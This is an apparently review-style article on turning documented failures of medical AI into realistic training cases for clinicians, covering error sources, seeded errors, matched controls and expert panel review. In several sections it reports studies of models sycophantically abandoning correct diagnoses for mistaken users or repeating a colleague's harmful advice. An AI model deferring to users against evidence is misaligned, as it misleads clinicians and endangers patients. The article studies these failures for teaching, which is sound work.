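Claiming to be a doctor can make sycophancy worse. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) had a user challenge five open-weight models with a false claim after the models had answered medical questions correctly. The models gave in 9.01% of the time to users presented as physicians and 5.05% of the time to laypeople. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to physicians 0.5% of the time, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 20.8% of the time. A trial cited by Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* suggests a similar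 effect with real clinicians. In 58 sampled cases, when the model answered after the clinician, its list included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. Those diagnoses weren't necessarily wrong, but a clinician who takes such agreement as a second opinion is partly getting their own opinion back.

### Images, reasoning and patient groups

An AI model can give the correct diagnosis and still report findings that aren't in the images. In *Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o Compared to Radiology Residents*, Tanyeri, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 45 emergency cases with abdominal CT images, symptoms and laboratory results. It named the correct diagnosis in 82% of them, about as often as the residents did. In separate sessions, the researchers gave it the same images without the clinical details and asked what it could see, and 75%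 of the findings it listed were not in the images.

GPT-4o probably reached many of its correct diagnoses from the clinical details, but this can't be confirmed from the study because the two answers came from different sessions. A training case must contain the correct diagnosis and the false findings in the same output. Researchers can collect such outputs if they score the reasoning separately from the answer, since an ordinary accuracy score would count them all as successes. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) describes one method, which splits a model's stated reasons into individual claims and, for exam questions, checks each against an explanation written by a person.

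Tanyeri also documented false positive findings, which newer models still produce. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a keyword search detected hallucinations in 71.1% of GPT-5.1's chest X-ray readings and 71.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's, though it may have misjudged some unusual wording. Depending on the model, 36.4% to 80.2% of outputs contained an error that a language model graded as severe. Those grades were within one point of human grades in 97.1% of a sample, which is a loose standard when the top grade is 3. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), radiology had the highest hallucination scores of eight specialties for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

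These are general-purpose models, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of the specialised software that hospitals use to read scans. The false aneurysm alarms described earlier are better examples for that software, because the AI had marked a particular harmless feature that a reader could examine. Missed findings are harder to collect because they are discovered only if someone else reads the image or the patient returns. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study in which lesions that radiologists found difficult to diagnose were also difficult for AI. A case writer who relies on radiologists to notice the AI's misses will therefore overlook some of the most important ones.

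Worse performance for a particular patient group is the failure with the weakest documentation. One summary in Kahl and colleagues' study left out premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual mood disorder, although the patient had changed medication because of it. The physician wondered whether the model was biased against mentioning troublesome symptoms in women. A single omission can't establish bias, because the tool also left out many other things. The summary would work as a case about omissions, but a case about bias would need evidence from many records that the tool performs worse for one group, and preferably two matched patients whose summaries differ.

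### Where the documentation comes from

Incident reports concern real patients, but they often lack the detail a case writer needs. Mui and colleagues point out that hospital reporting systems usually have no place to record the AI's input, its exact output or the model version. Clinicians also have to suspect the AI before they report it, so reports leave out the unnoticed errors that training most needs to cover. A library built only from incident reports would be full of mistakes that clinicians already catch.

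Regulators' device databases are narrower, because they collect reports about products that the law treats as medical devices. They would not normally cover general chatbots or decision-support software that qualifies for the US exemption described earlier. These databases may alert a case writer to a recurring fault in image-reading software, but the writer would still need the image and the software's output to build a case.

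Published evaluations are the best source on how often a failure happens, because researchers run many cases with known answers and count the errors. Their weaknesses are artificial tasks and old models. Kahl and colleagues' article appeared in January 2026, but the physicians tested the tool in August and September 2024, when its model was already more than a year old.

A local audit examines how the tool that learners will use performs on their own hospital's records. The San Diego study was such an audit, done before the tool went into use. Physicians' written comments described faults in some summaries they had rated as good, so ratings alone would have missed those faults. The 46 omissions can't be treated as an error rate, because they include only those that ten physicians noticed and chose to mention, and missing information is easy to overlook. A sensible approach is to use published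 evaluations to establish that a failure recurs, then look in a local audit or incident review for an actual output that shows it.

### How an AI morbidity and mortality review works

Mui and colleagues propose a form of incident review that would preserve more of this detail. It adapts the surgical morbidity and mortality conference, in which a department discusses complications and deaths to learn from them without blaming individuals. A review starts when a clinician's report, chart review, routine monitoring or an audit identifies an error, a near miss or an unsafe way of working that involves AI output. The incident need not have harmed anyone, and the AI's contribution need only be plausible. The scheme covers clinicians' use of unapproved chatbots but not patients' own use at home, so it would exclude the leukaemia case.

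The frontline clinician fills in a form with the setting, the tool, the user's role and the clinical situation, and copies in the prompt and the output. They then describe what was wrong, what harm it caused or could have caused, and what a safe output would have been, with supporting literature. In one of the paper's examples, a 72-year-old on warfarin, an anticoagulant, has a suspected urinary infection. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, and said no further medication review was necessary. A safe output would have included a warning about the interaction, an alternative antibiotic where appropriate and a recommendation to check the patient's clotting.

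Staff save the evidence early, because a later update may make the output impossible to reproduce. Investigators then try to establish the technical facts:

- the exact version, settings and instructions of the tool
- its approved use, and how the clinician actually used it
- where the input data came from, and whether any was missing, outdated or contradictory
- whether logs exist, and whether monitoring should have detected the problem

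If some of these facts are unavailable, the review goes ahead and records the gaps.

A panel with clinical, technical and patient-safety expertise classifies the event by trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action. In the warfarin example, the trigger was choosing an antibiotic for an older patient on warfarin, the mechanism was a failure to recognise a drug interaction, and the clinical pathway was a recommendation that raised the risk of bleeding. The corrective actions included an automatic interaction check and review by a pharmacist. The panel names someone to carry out the actions, sets a timeline and follows up.

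The completed form contains much of what a training case needs. The prompt provides the patient's details, the output provides the error, and the clinician's safe output can be a first draft of the reference answer. The mechanism identifies the failure mode, so a writer can look for other examples of it.

Hospitals have not yet tested whether the process works. The paper's five examples are responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to illustrative prompts. None came from a patient incident, although the forms list each as a clinician's report. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who would be expected to understand their own categories.

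### Choosing which failures to teach

Failures should be chosen for severity as well as frequency, because many common errors are minor. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors in summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a low potential for harm on average. By contrast, 44% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found could have affected diagnosis or management. A library should include the frequent failures and reserve some places for rare ones that could kill, such as the daily methotrexate.

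One physician in the San Diego study reported that an AI summary called a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) moderate when the cardiology note called it severe. That one-word error could delay treatment. The article's discussion reverses the two words, which would make the error an exaggeration that could lead to unnecessary treatment. A case writer should check the original AI output before building a case on a published description.

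The learner must also be able to find the error with the information at hand. For each failure, the table lists the most recent models that the studies above tested and where a clinician could look for the error.

| Failure mode | Recent models that failed | Study | Where the error can be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or citation | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 | *RxScribe Bench* | The source document or the cited paper |
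| Omission from a summary | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Kahl and colleagues | Elsewhere in the record |
| Repeated false statement | Claude Opus 4.7 (one output) | Mui and colleagues | Medical knowledge or a drug reference |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Manoranjan and colleagues | The earlier conversation and the patient's findings |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | GPT-4o (indirect evidence) | Tanyeri and colleagues | The image or record behind each stated reason |
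| False image finding | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash | *HalluCXR* | The image |
| Worse performance in a group | GPT-4 (one possible instance) | Kahl and colleagues | A comparison across many patients |

A failure that shows up only across many patients is a poor subject for a single case, however important it is. An omission is a good subject only if the learner has the record as well as the summary. The repeated false statement is suitable for learners who know the drug or can look it up. Models also change, so a library has to retire cases once the failures behind them become outdated.

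It also matters whether clinicians make the same mistakes as the AI. Physicians in the melanoma study rarely corrected the error when they and the AI were both wrong. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit that would show how often both are wrong. Clinicians at a hospital record their diagnosis and plan for each case before seeing any AI output. A locked version of the model then works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong.

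In the paper's hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). The example's rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times as high, so the clinician and the model are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance.

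Amoei and colleagues designed the audit to help hospitals decide whether to adopt a model, but it could also help them choose training cases. The model is wrong in 75 of the 1,000 cases, and clinicians working alone are right in 60 of those. These 60 potential false conflicts are the best suited to adversarial cases. Clinicians might still follow the model once they see its output, so the proposal includes a second round in which they use it. In the other 15, both are wrong, and clinicians need teaching about the disease itself. Cases from one model may also suit another, because models tend to make similar errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians'.

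Amoei and colleagues describe the audit as conceptual, and they know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases. Using the audit to decide whether to adopt a model would also take a lot of work. In their example, a model passes only if the hospital has enough cases to be confident that shared errors do not exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. Even if the errors were truly independent, only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases would pass, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Choosing training cases is easier, because a case writer needs good examples of errors that only the model makes and doesn't need a precise estimate of the overlap.

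## How is a documented failure turned into a realistic case?

A documented failure usually needs more detail before a clinician can practise on it. It may be only a percentage, or a single line from an AI output without the record that would show the line is wrong. A case writer has to add a patient, the evidence against the output, a correct version for comparison and an answer that experts will accept. Most published methods for doing this come from researchers who build cases to test AI models, and writers of training cases can adapt them.

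### Fitting the patient to the failure

The case writer first states the failure mode and the learning goal, each in one sentence. The failure mode needs to be specific enough to determine what the record must contain, such as "The summary leaves out an anticoagulant that appears elsewhere in the record" rather than "AI makes medication errors." The goal might then be for the learner to compare the medication list with the clinic letters before approving surgery, which an assessor can observe.

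Lists of error types help at this stage. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled 13 types from published studies of medical AI, including missed contraindications, wrong doses and failure to ask for missing information. To test whether automated marking schemes detect such errors, they inserted them into AI answers to medical questions. They used an error type only when two models agreed that it suited the answer, because a wrong dose, for example, can only appear in an answer that mentions a drug. A case writer similarly has to check that the failure suits the patient.

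The patient can come from a real record or be invented. For *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, researchers wrote 40 vignettes based on real patients and added 14 from an earlier study. They arranged each one under the same headings. After three physicians flagged any that were too simple or too rare, 30 remained. The researchers never released the vignettes, so that no model could have trained on them. Learners may also pass answers on, which gives a training library another reason to keep its cases private.

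A real record contains clutter, such as outdated medication lists and copied notes, which is much of what makes an omission hard to find. But removing the patient's identity can damage the clue that reveals the error. If the case writer changes one date and not the others, a drug may appear to stop before it started. Changing the patient's age may make a correct dose wrong.

Invented patients avoid the privacy problem, but clinicians can often tell they are invented. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), clinicians judged whether the cases used to evaluate an AI agent were real or synthetic. They recognised synthetic cases 86.4% of the time, though they also mistook real cases for synthetic ones 36.5% of the time. An artificial look does little harm if every case in a library shares it, but if the control cases come from real records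 and the adversarial ones are invented, trainees could use it to pick out the adversarial cases.

### Getting the wrong output

The writer harvests an error by running a real model and keeping its mistake. For *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, researchers re-entered each question that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered wrongly in a new chat, this time asking for reasons. They analysed only the questions that the model got wrong again. Repeating the questions helps a case writer avoid using an error that the model rarely makes. The researchers also reported the date of each session, which a case record needs too.

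Some documented errors make better training cases than others. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares AI-written discharge instructions with a physician's. The physician had told the patient to stop atenolol because metoprolol was replacing it, and to take two anticoagulants. One model left out every medication instruction, which most clinicians would probably notice. A second model mentioned metoprolol and both anticoagulants but did not tell the patient to stop atenolol. The study rightly presents the second version as better, but it would also make the better training case, because it looks complete and a patient who followed it might take two drugs that slow the heart in the same way.

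A writer who cannot find a suitable mistake can insert one. Farrow and colleagues began with an answer by OpenAI's o3 model and had a second model add one error and leave the rest unchanged. A program then checked that the declared edits accounted for every change. Another model checked that the error was present, that it could affect the patient's care and that the text read fluently. The researchers allowed one more attempt at each answer that failed, and discarded it if it failed again.

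Seeding gives the writer full control, but Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors represent real AI output less well than natural ones do. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination tests, warns that success on synthetic errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. That warning concerns software, but learners might also become good at finding the case writer's mistakes without getting better at finding the AI's.

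In a compromise that *Mycelium* classes as "semi-natural", researchers create conditions that make a mistake likely, for instance by withholding text the model needs, and then let the model make the mistake. In the surgical example, the writer could give the model the record without the family doctor's letter, then put the letter back before the learner sees the record. The summary would be in the model's own words and would omit apixaban. But the model could not have included the drug, so the notes must explain how the omission arose.

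Some researchers simulate a whole AI system, as Lyell and colleagues did with their prescribing software. The learner uses what looks like a working tool, but the researchers have chosen what it will show. The simulation can reveal whether the learner opens the record or the drug reference before accepting the output. A simulated chatbot is harder to build because learners will ask it follow-up questions. If a live model writes the replies, it may correct its own error halfway through the exercise.

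| Source of the wrong output | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested | High, because the mistake and the wording are the model's own | Low, because the writer must take the errors that occur | Many outputs to run and check for each usable error |
| Elicited by withholding information | Natural wording, artificial cause | Moderate | A few attempts for each case |
| Seeded | Depends on the writer's skill | High | Little for each case, plus checks for giveaways |
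| Simulated system | Realistic screen and workflow, usually with seeded errors | Highest, including the order and timing of errors | Software as well as cases |

The costs in the table are estimated from the work involved, not measured. It makes sense to harvest errors where possible and seed only dangerous ones that are too rare to collect. Even a seeded error should copy one that a real system has made.

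### How seeded errors give themselves away

An inserted error may stand out because of its style. AI notes tend to keep an even tone, so a blunt sentence typed by a busy doctor is easy to spot. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) describes the same problem in software that learns to detect hallucinations from synthetic examples. The software may pick up on superficial features instead of the error itself. The paper's remedy was to have a language model list the style, length and tone of genuine text, and to add that list to the instructions for generating errors. A case writer can do the same, or can ask the model that wrote the original output to rewrite the passage with the error in it.

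Absurd content also gives an error away. One of Farrow and colleagues' examples is a hundredfold overdose, and catching it shows little more than that the learner read the text. Another changes a blood-pressure target from below 130/80 to below 135/85, which nobody would catch from the tone. Subtle errors can be trivial, though, and trivial errors teach learners to quibble. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the inserted errors, and in about a fifth of their assessments they judged that the error would not change the patient's diagnosis or management.

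An inserted error can also contradict the rest of the output. Suppose the writer changes "severe" aortic stenosis to "moderate" but leaves in the urgent referral for valve surgery. The learner may notice the mismatch without opening the cardiology note, so the writer has to revise the rest of the output to fit moderate stenosis. Editing only the wrong outputs can also leave traces, so it helps to reword a sentence or two in the correct ones without changing their meaning.

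A simple test is to show both versions to colleagues without the patient's record and ask which is wrong. If the error is an omission or an altered fact, they should do no better than guessing. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran a similar comparison with AI judges by inserting clinical errors into runs in which an AI agent had worked correctly with health records. When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and access to the clinical evidence made them significantly more reliable. People reviewing a good omission case should likewise miss the error without the record and catch it more reliably with it. The test does not suit errors that contradict general medical knowledge, because a reader can catch those without the record.

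### Evidence and difficulty

Learners need a fair chance to find the error, so the case must contain the evidence that exposes it or let them look it up. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to 78 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and dropped 17, mainly because the opening presentation did not contain enough information to reach the diagnosis. A case writer can ask a clinician who has not seen the answer to point to the passage or reference that proves the AI output wrong. If the clinician can't, the case needs more evidence or a different error.

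Difficulty depends partly on where that evidence is. Apixaban on the first page of the record makes an easy case, and apixaban in one letter among forty pages makes a hard one. The plausibility of the wrong answer matters too. Lopez and colleagues sorted wrong diagnoses into three grades:

- high quality, meaning that the published discussion of the case treated the diagnosis as hard to dismiss
- low quality, meaning that the patient's findings contradicted it or it fitted the case poorly
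- poor quality, meaning that only an inexperienced clinician would consider it

In one study, researchers took wrong diagnoses that had been graded for quality and argued for them to AI models that had already chosen the right diagnosis. In 20 of 21 model configurations, the model switched more often when the wrong diagnosis was of high quality. Case writers can use these grades as a scale of difficulty, but clinicians may not find the same cases hard.

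A persuasive explanation does not always make an error harder to resist, at least for models. GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the argument against it included reasons and 16.5% when it was a bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). A writer who adds an explanation to make a case harder should therefore test the case with and without it on a few learners.

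### The matched control

The matched control keeps the same patient, record and layout, and changes only the AI output. For the man awaiting surgery, the control is the same half-page summary with apixaban on the list. No learner should see both versions, because the second would reveal the answer to the first. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues followed this rule in their breast-imaging reports.

Ghafouri's results show why correct runs are needed as a control. Judges who saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe. If the test had contained only faulty runs, this tendency to over-flag would have looked like success at detecting errors.

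The writer has to check every line of the control, including the lines that are the same in both versions. Farrow and colleagues did not verify that their original answers were free of errors. An automated check of a sample against evidence from web searches flagged unsupported claims in 55.3% of the originals, and it is unclear how many were real mistakes. Undetected errors are tolerable in a study of marking schemes, but in training, a learner who correctly identified one in the control would lose marks.

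In the surgical example's other control, the output is the same but the record differs, because the patient's cardiologist had stopped the anticoagulant. Without such cases, learners could learn that a missing anticoagulant is always a mistake and apply that rule without opening the record. A library should contain both kinds of control.

### The answer, the notes and the source

The reference answer identifies the error, cites the evidence and describes a safe output. It should also list other acceptable responses, because more than one plan is often reasonable. The writer drafts this answer before an expert panel reviews the case. The debriefing notes explain why the error looked plausible, how it could have harmed the patient and how a clinician would check for it at work.

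Finally, the writer records the published source or incident, the model and its version, the prompt, the date, any changes to the output, and the number of attempts. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and found that models often repeated a harmful suggestion in some runs but not others. An error that appears once in 20 runs may still be worth using in a case, but the teacher shouldn't present it as typical.

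### Two sets built to test AI

*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 synthetic cases of non-small cell lung cancer to test whether AI models can check treatment recommendations. The cases are set in a molecular tumour board, where specialists use the genetic changes in a patient's tumour to choose a treatment. They draw on public databases, including 464 records that link genetic changes to drugs, and the labels of 20 approved therapies. In 200 cases, the recommended drug suits the patient. The other 300 contain five types of error, with 60 cases of each.

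| Error type | What is wrong | What a learner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | The drug has no proven use for this genetic change | Access to drug labels |
| Wrong context | The evidence for the drug comes from another cancer | The evidence, with the cancer type stated |
| Missing critical information | The case lacks a fact such as the stage or earlier treatment | A record to search for it |
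| Hallucinated variant | The recommendation treats an unproven genetic change as a target | The laboratory report |
| Unsafe overconfidence | The drug fits but the recommendation omits a warning, for example about frailty | An agreed view of when a missing warning makes the output wrong |

The cases would need several changes before oncologists could train on them. Ashrafi and colleagues designed the errors by category, so a writer would have to find real AI outputs that contain the same mistakes. They also don't describe the clean cases as matched pairs. Each case does come with a written rationale for its label, which could become the first draft of the debriefing notes.

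A case may also need more response options than accept and reject. Ashrafi and colleagues use four labels: supported, partially supported, unsupported and insufficient information. A drug that suits the tumour but needs caution in a frail patient is "partially supported", so learners would need a way to accept it with a warning. One of the two oncologists who checked 50 cases disagreed with the label on 16, mostly over whether the case gave enough information or whether the treatment was the best available.

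Some of the errors may be too easy to detect. GPT-4o, without any extra help, correctly labelled all 120 cases with a wrong drug or a wrong context. A rule-based program that used no language model reached 91.2% accuracy across the 500 cases. The program and the labels share the same design, which partly explains its success. But a learner who worked out the rules could also score well without much clinical judgement.

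Lopez and colleagues built their set for the opposite situation, in which a clinician misleads the AI. A fifth-year medical student wrote three to six bad next steps for each of the 61 remaining journal cases, 259 in all. An inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest any of these steps, but each would delay the diagnosis, postpone necessary treatment, expose the patient to needless tests or lead the team in the wrong direction. A clinician with at least five years' experience reviewed them. Clinicians then rated their potential harm, and the researchers dropped 13 rated harmless. The researchers presented the bad steps to the models as a colleague's advice, along with a list of possible diagnoses that omitted the correct one.

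The models' replies are better training material than the 259 steps themselves. If the steps were presented to learners as AI advice, they would be seeded errors in the style of an inexperienced doctor. Many models repeated the harmful steps as their own, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one run, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. A training case could show a colleague's mistaken note, the AI's reply and the patient's findings. The learner would have to recognise that the AI had repeated the note without confirming it.

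Lopez and colleagues can share their list of steps and harm ratings but not the vignettes, because the journal owns the case records. The cases are also diagnostic puzzles that many learners would fail even with no AI involved, and those learners need to study the disease first. A case writer would do better to apply the method to more ordinary patients.

### Letting an AI draft the case

Writing cases takes time, and a language model can write a patient history in seconds. In *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues (2026) compared examination stations written by GPT-4o with stations written by a teacher. A station is a short practical test in which a student handles a clinical situation, sometimes with an actor, while an examiner fills in a marking grid. GPT-4o and the teacher each wrote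 five, with similar learning objectives. Seven physicians who did not know who had written each station judged whether it was good enough to use. Most approved each of the teacher's five stations, but only one of GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o's clinical situations were mostly realistic, and its laboratory results raised no concerns. The main weakness was the marking grids, which did not always match the learning objectives or the clinical data. A training case's reference answer is vulnerable to the same problem because it serves the same purpose as a marking grid.

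The time savings were modest. Writing a station took a median of 24 minutes with GPT-4o and 54 minutes by hand, a difference that was not statistically significant. The teacher had also spent 24 hours refining the prompt. At about half an hour saved per station, the teacher would have to write roughly 50 stations to recover that time, not counting any corrections to the content. The comparison is small, and one teacher wrote both the prompt and the human stations. The researchers used GPT-4o in August 2024, so newer models may well do better.

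Shorter texts seem to cause fewer problems. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, GPT-4 drafted brief vignettes of common conditions from a medical textbook, along with some deliberately wrong recommendations. Neither the researchers nor the reviewing physician had to correct a reference diagnosis. But only one physician reviewed the material, and GPT-4 made the errors on request, which is weak evidence that it would make them unprompted.

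Szychowiak and colleagues suggest that experts write the marking grid first and then let the model draft a scenario to fit it. This approach also suits adversarial cases. A model should not write the reference answer to a case about its own mistake, because it may repeat it.

### A worked example

The following illustrative case does not come from an existing library and starts from the warfarin report by Mui and colleagues. The patient in the prompt takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation and has burning and frequent urination, without fever or flank pain. The latest INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, was 2.3. The model recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one double-strength tablet twice a day for five days.

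The prompt leaves out facts a learner would want, such as the patient's sex. Doctors often treat urinary infections differently in men. An allergy to sulfa drugs would add a second error. Nitrofurantoin, one of the alternatives Mui and colleagues suggest, is suitable only if the kidneys work well enough. The writer therefore makes the patient a woman with no drug allergies and adequate kidney function.

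These additions change the model's input, so the writer runs the new version several times. If the model repeats its mistake, the new output replaces the old one. If it doesn't, the writer can still use the original output but must note in the record that it came from a shorter prompt. The clinician's form has no field for the output's date, so the writer adds the date of the new runs.

Warfarin goes on the medication list among eight other drugs. Hiding it in an old letter would make the case harder but would also change the lesson. In the documented failure, the model had information about the warfarin but failed to act on it. A learner who found the drug only in a letter would assume that the AI had never received that information.

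| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Missed interaction between a new drug and a current one |
| Learning goal | Check a recommended prescription against the medication list before accepting it |
| Patient | Woman of 72 with atrial fibrillation and symptoms of a urinary infection; INR 2.3; no allergies; adequate kidney function |
| Wrong output | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for five days, with no further medication review |
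| What exposes the error | Warfarin on the medication list and the interaction entry in a drug reference |
| Difficulty | Moderate: the antibiotic suits the infection, and warfarin is one of nine drugs |
| Matched control | Same patient; the output recommends nitrofurantoin and an INR check |
| Control with the same output | A similar woman who takes no warfarin or other interacting drug |
| Reference answer | Reject; choose an alternative such as nitrofurantoin or fosfomycin, and review the warfarin and INR monitoring |
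| Debriefing notes | Ask where the learner looked, what the interaction could cause and how to record the override |
| Source | Mui and colleagues (2026); Claude Opus 4.7; a test prompt, not a patient incident; facts added by the writer; dates and results of new runs |
| Status | Draft, awaiting panel review |

In the control with the same output, a learner could reject a recommendation that the writer meant to be correct, because five days is longer than the usual course of this antibiotic. Harvested outputs often have small flaws like this. The panel has to decide whether the length of the course matters. If it does, the writer must correct it in both versions and record the edit.

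### What changes for an image case

In an image case, the picture holds most of the evidence, so it has to be accurate. When Szychowiak and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a chest X-ray of pneumonia in the right lower lung, the image showed no pneumonia there but included an extra rib. GPT-4o's heart tracings were also wrong, and the researchers replaced them with real ones. Image generators have improved since 2024, but a specialist would still have to check every structure, and a learner might reasonably report any oddity as a finding. It is safer to use a real image and alter only the AI's mark, grade or written report.

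Removing the patient's identity from an image takes more care than removing it from text. Names and dates can be stored in the image file or printed on the picture, and a head scan can show a recognisable face.

A seeded mark also has to go where software might plausibly put it, as with the false alarms in the aneurysm study, because a mark placed at random on healthy tissue would be much easier to dismiss. The seeded mark should match the tool's correct marks in colour, size and confidence score.

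The writer also needs proof of what the image shows, such as a biopsy, a later scan or agreement between specialists. Proof matters most for a missed finding, because the wrong output is an image with no mark on it. The matched control is the same image with the finding marked, and a normal image without marks guards against learners reporting disease in every image. The writer can set the difficulty by asking several clinicians to read the image without AI. If hardly any of them find the abnormality, the case tests the ability to read the image more than the willingness to question the AI. Learners also need a proper screen and the complete set of slices, since a small nodule that is clear on a radiology workstation may be invisible on a phone.

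## How does an expert panel decide that a case is sound?

The warfarin case is still a draft. One writer added the patient's details, set the difficulty and wrote the reference answer. A mistake in any of these could teach learners something false, so an expert panel has to approve each case before learners see it. Most methods for running such a panel come from questionnaire design, guideline writing and building question sets to test AI.

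### Five separate judgements

If panel members give a case one overall mark, a realistic patient can make up for a doubtful reference answer. It is safer to ask them five questions and record the answers separately.

| Judgement | Question about the warfarin case | If the panel says no |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Is it right to reject the prescription and choose an alternative such as nitrofurantoin? | Correct the answer or drop the case |
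| AI output | Is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with no further medication review wrong for this patient? | Consider the output for use as a control |
| Clinical importance | Could the error harm her or change her treatment? | Choose a more serious error |
| Realism | Could this patient, record and output turn up at work? | Rewrite the details |
| Findability | Could a competent clinician catch the error with the record and a drug reference? | Add evidence or move it |

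An output can differ from the reference answer without being wrong. Some doctors would give this antibiotic to a patient on warfarin if they also arranged an early INR test, and a panel might accept that plan. The documented output is wrong because it also included the claim that no further medication review was necessary. A panel that only compared the output with the reference answer would miss the difference between an acceptable alternative and an error.

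Panel members also need an agreed standard for what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in notes by three AI scribes, tools that draft notes from consultations. A physician judged 30 claimed errors without knowing that the study's verification panel had upheld 21 and rejected nine. The physician applied an ordinary reporting standard and endorsed both groups. The panel had evidently been stricter, and neither standard is obviously right for a training case.

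A written rule helps. *MedVAL* (2025), a study of automated checking of medical text, instructed physicians to record a factual inconsistency only if it affected clinical understanding, decisions or safety, and to cite the exact words. This rule keeps trivial slips out of the count, but it merges two of the judgements in the table. A case panel should make them separately, because even a harmless slip in a control case gives a careful learner a reason to reject that case.

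Plausibility is poor evidence that a case is medically accurate. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of cases written by AI, found that experts and students generally rated them plausible. But in one of the reviewed studies, students' satisfaction did not match experts' ratings of accuracy and safety. Weak spots included the timeline of the illness and the examination findings, so a panel should read those parts closely. Other faults are easier to spot. *Artificial Intelligence in Script Concordance Test Development*, a guide for medical teachers, gives the example of a patient with an impossible oxygen saturation of 110%.

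Whether a clinician can find the error depends on the AI output as well as the record. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined physicians who had answered a question correctly and then received wrong advice from a language model. They resisted the advice 92% of the time when it lacked a supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. A panel should therefore open every reference in an AI output. A citation that supports the wrong answer makes the case much harder, perhaps harder than the writer intended, and may mean the answer is less wrong than the writer thought.

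### Who sits on the panel

The panel for the warfarin case needs a doctor who often treats urinary infections and a pharmacist who knows the interaction. Experts may overestimate how easily others would notice an error in their own field, so a recently qualified doctor can probably better judge how hard the error is to find. Someone familiar with the AI tool can say whether the output looks typical. The case's writer can answer questions but shouldn't vote.

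The choice of members can bias the result, especially if the writer picks close colleagues with the same habits. *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data* describes a panel on wasteful care whose organisers matched each topic to the relevant medical societies and asked each society to appoint a representative and a substitute. A hospital could do the same on a small scale by letting the pharmacy and each department nominate their own reviewers.

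Panel members also need checking. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians judged whether AI answers were safe. One labelled 5.8% of the answers in one set unsafe, then 87.8% in another. The same physician gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers and flagged none as cut off, while the other two flagged 17 and 19. The researchers excluded this physician's ratings. With only three raters, one careless member can decide every case on which the other two disagree, so it helps to slip in a few outputs whose status is already certain and see how each member rates them.

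### Solving the case before seeing the output

Panel members should solve the case alone before they see the AI's answer. They are clinicians, and AI output can mislead them as it misled the radiologists in the mammography experiment. If they read the AI's answer first, they may approve a wrong answer or fail to notice that a case has two reasonable answers.

Each panel member first reads the record and the clinical question, then writes down a decision with reasons. For the man awaiting bowel surgery, the member lists his regular medicines from the forty-page record and decides whether the operation can go ahead. The member then reads the AI summary, without being told whether the case is adversarial or a control, and marks any errors. The member sees the writer's reference answer last. If a member reads the whole record and still leaves out apixaban, the drug may be hard to find there,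 which the panel could not have learned if everyone had seen the answer first.

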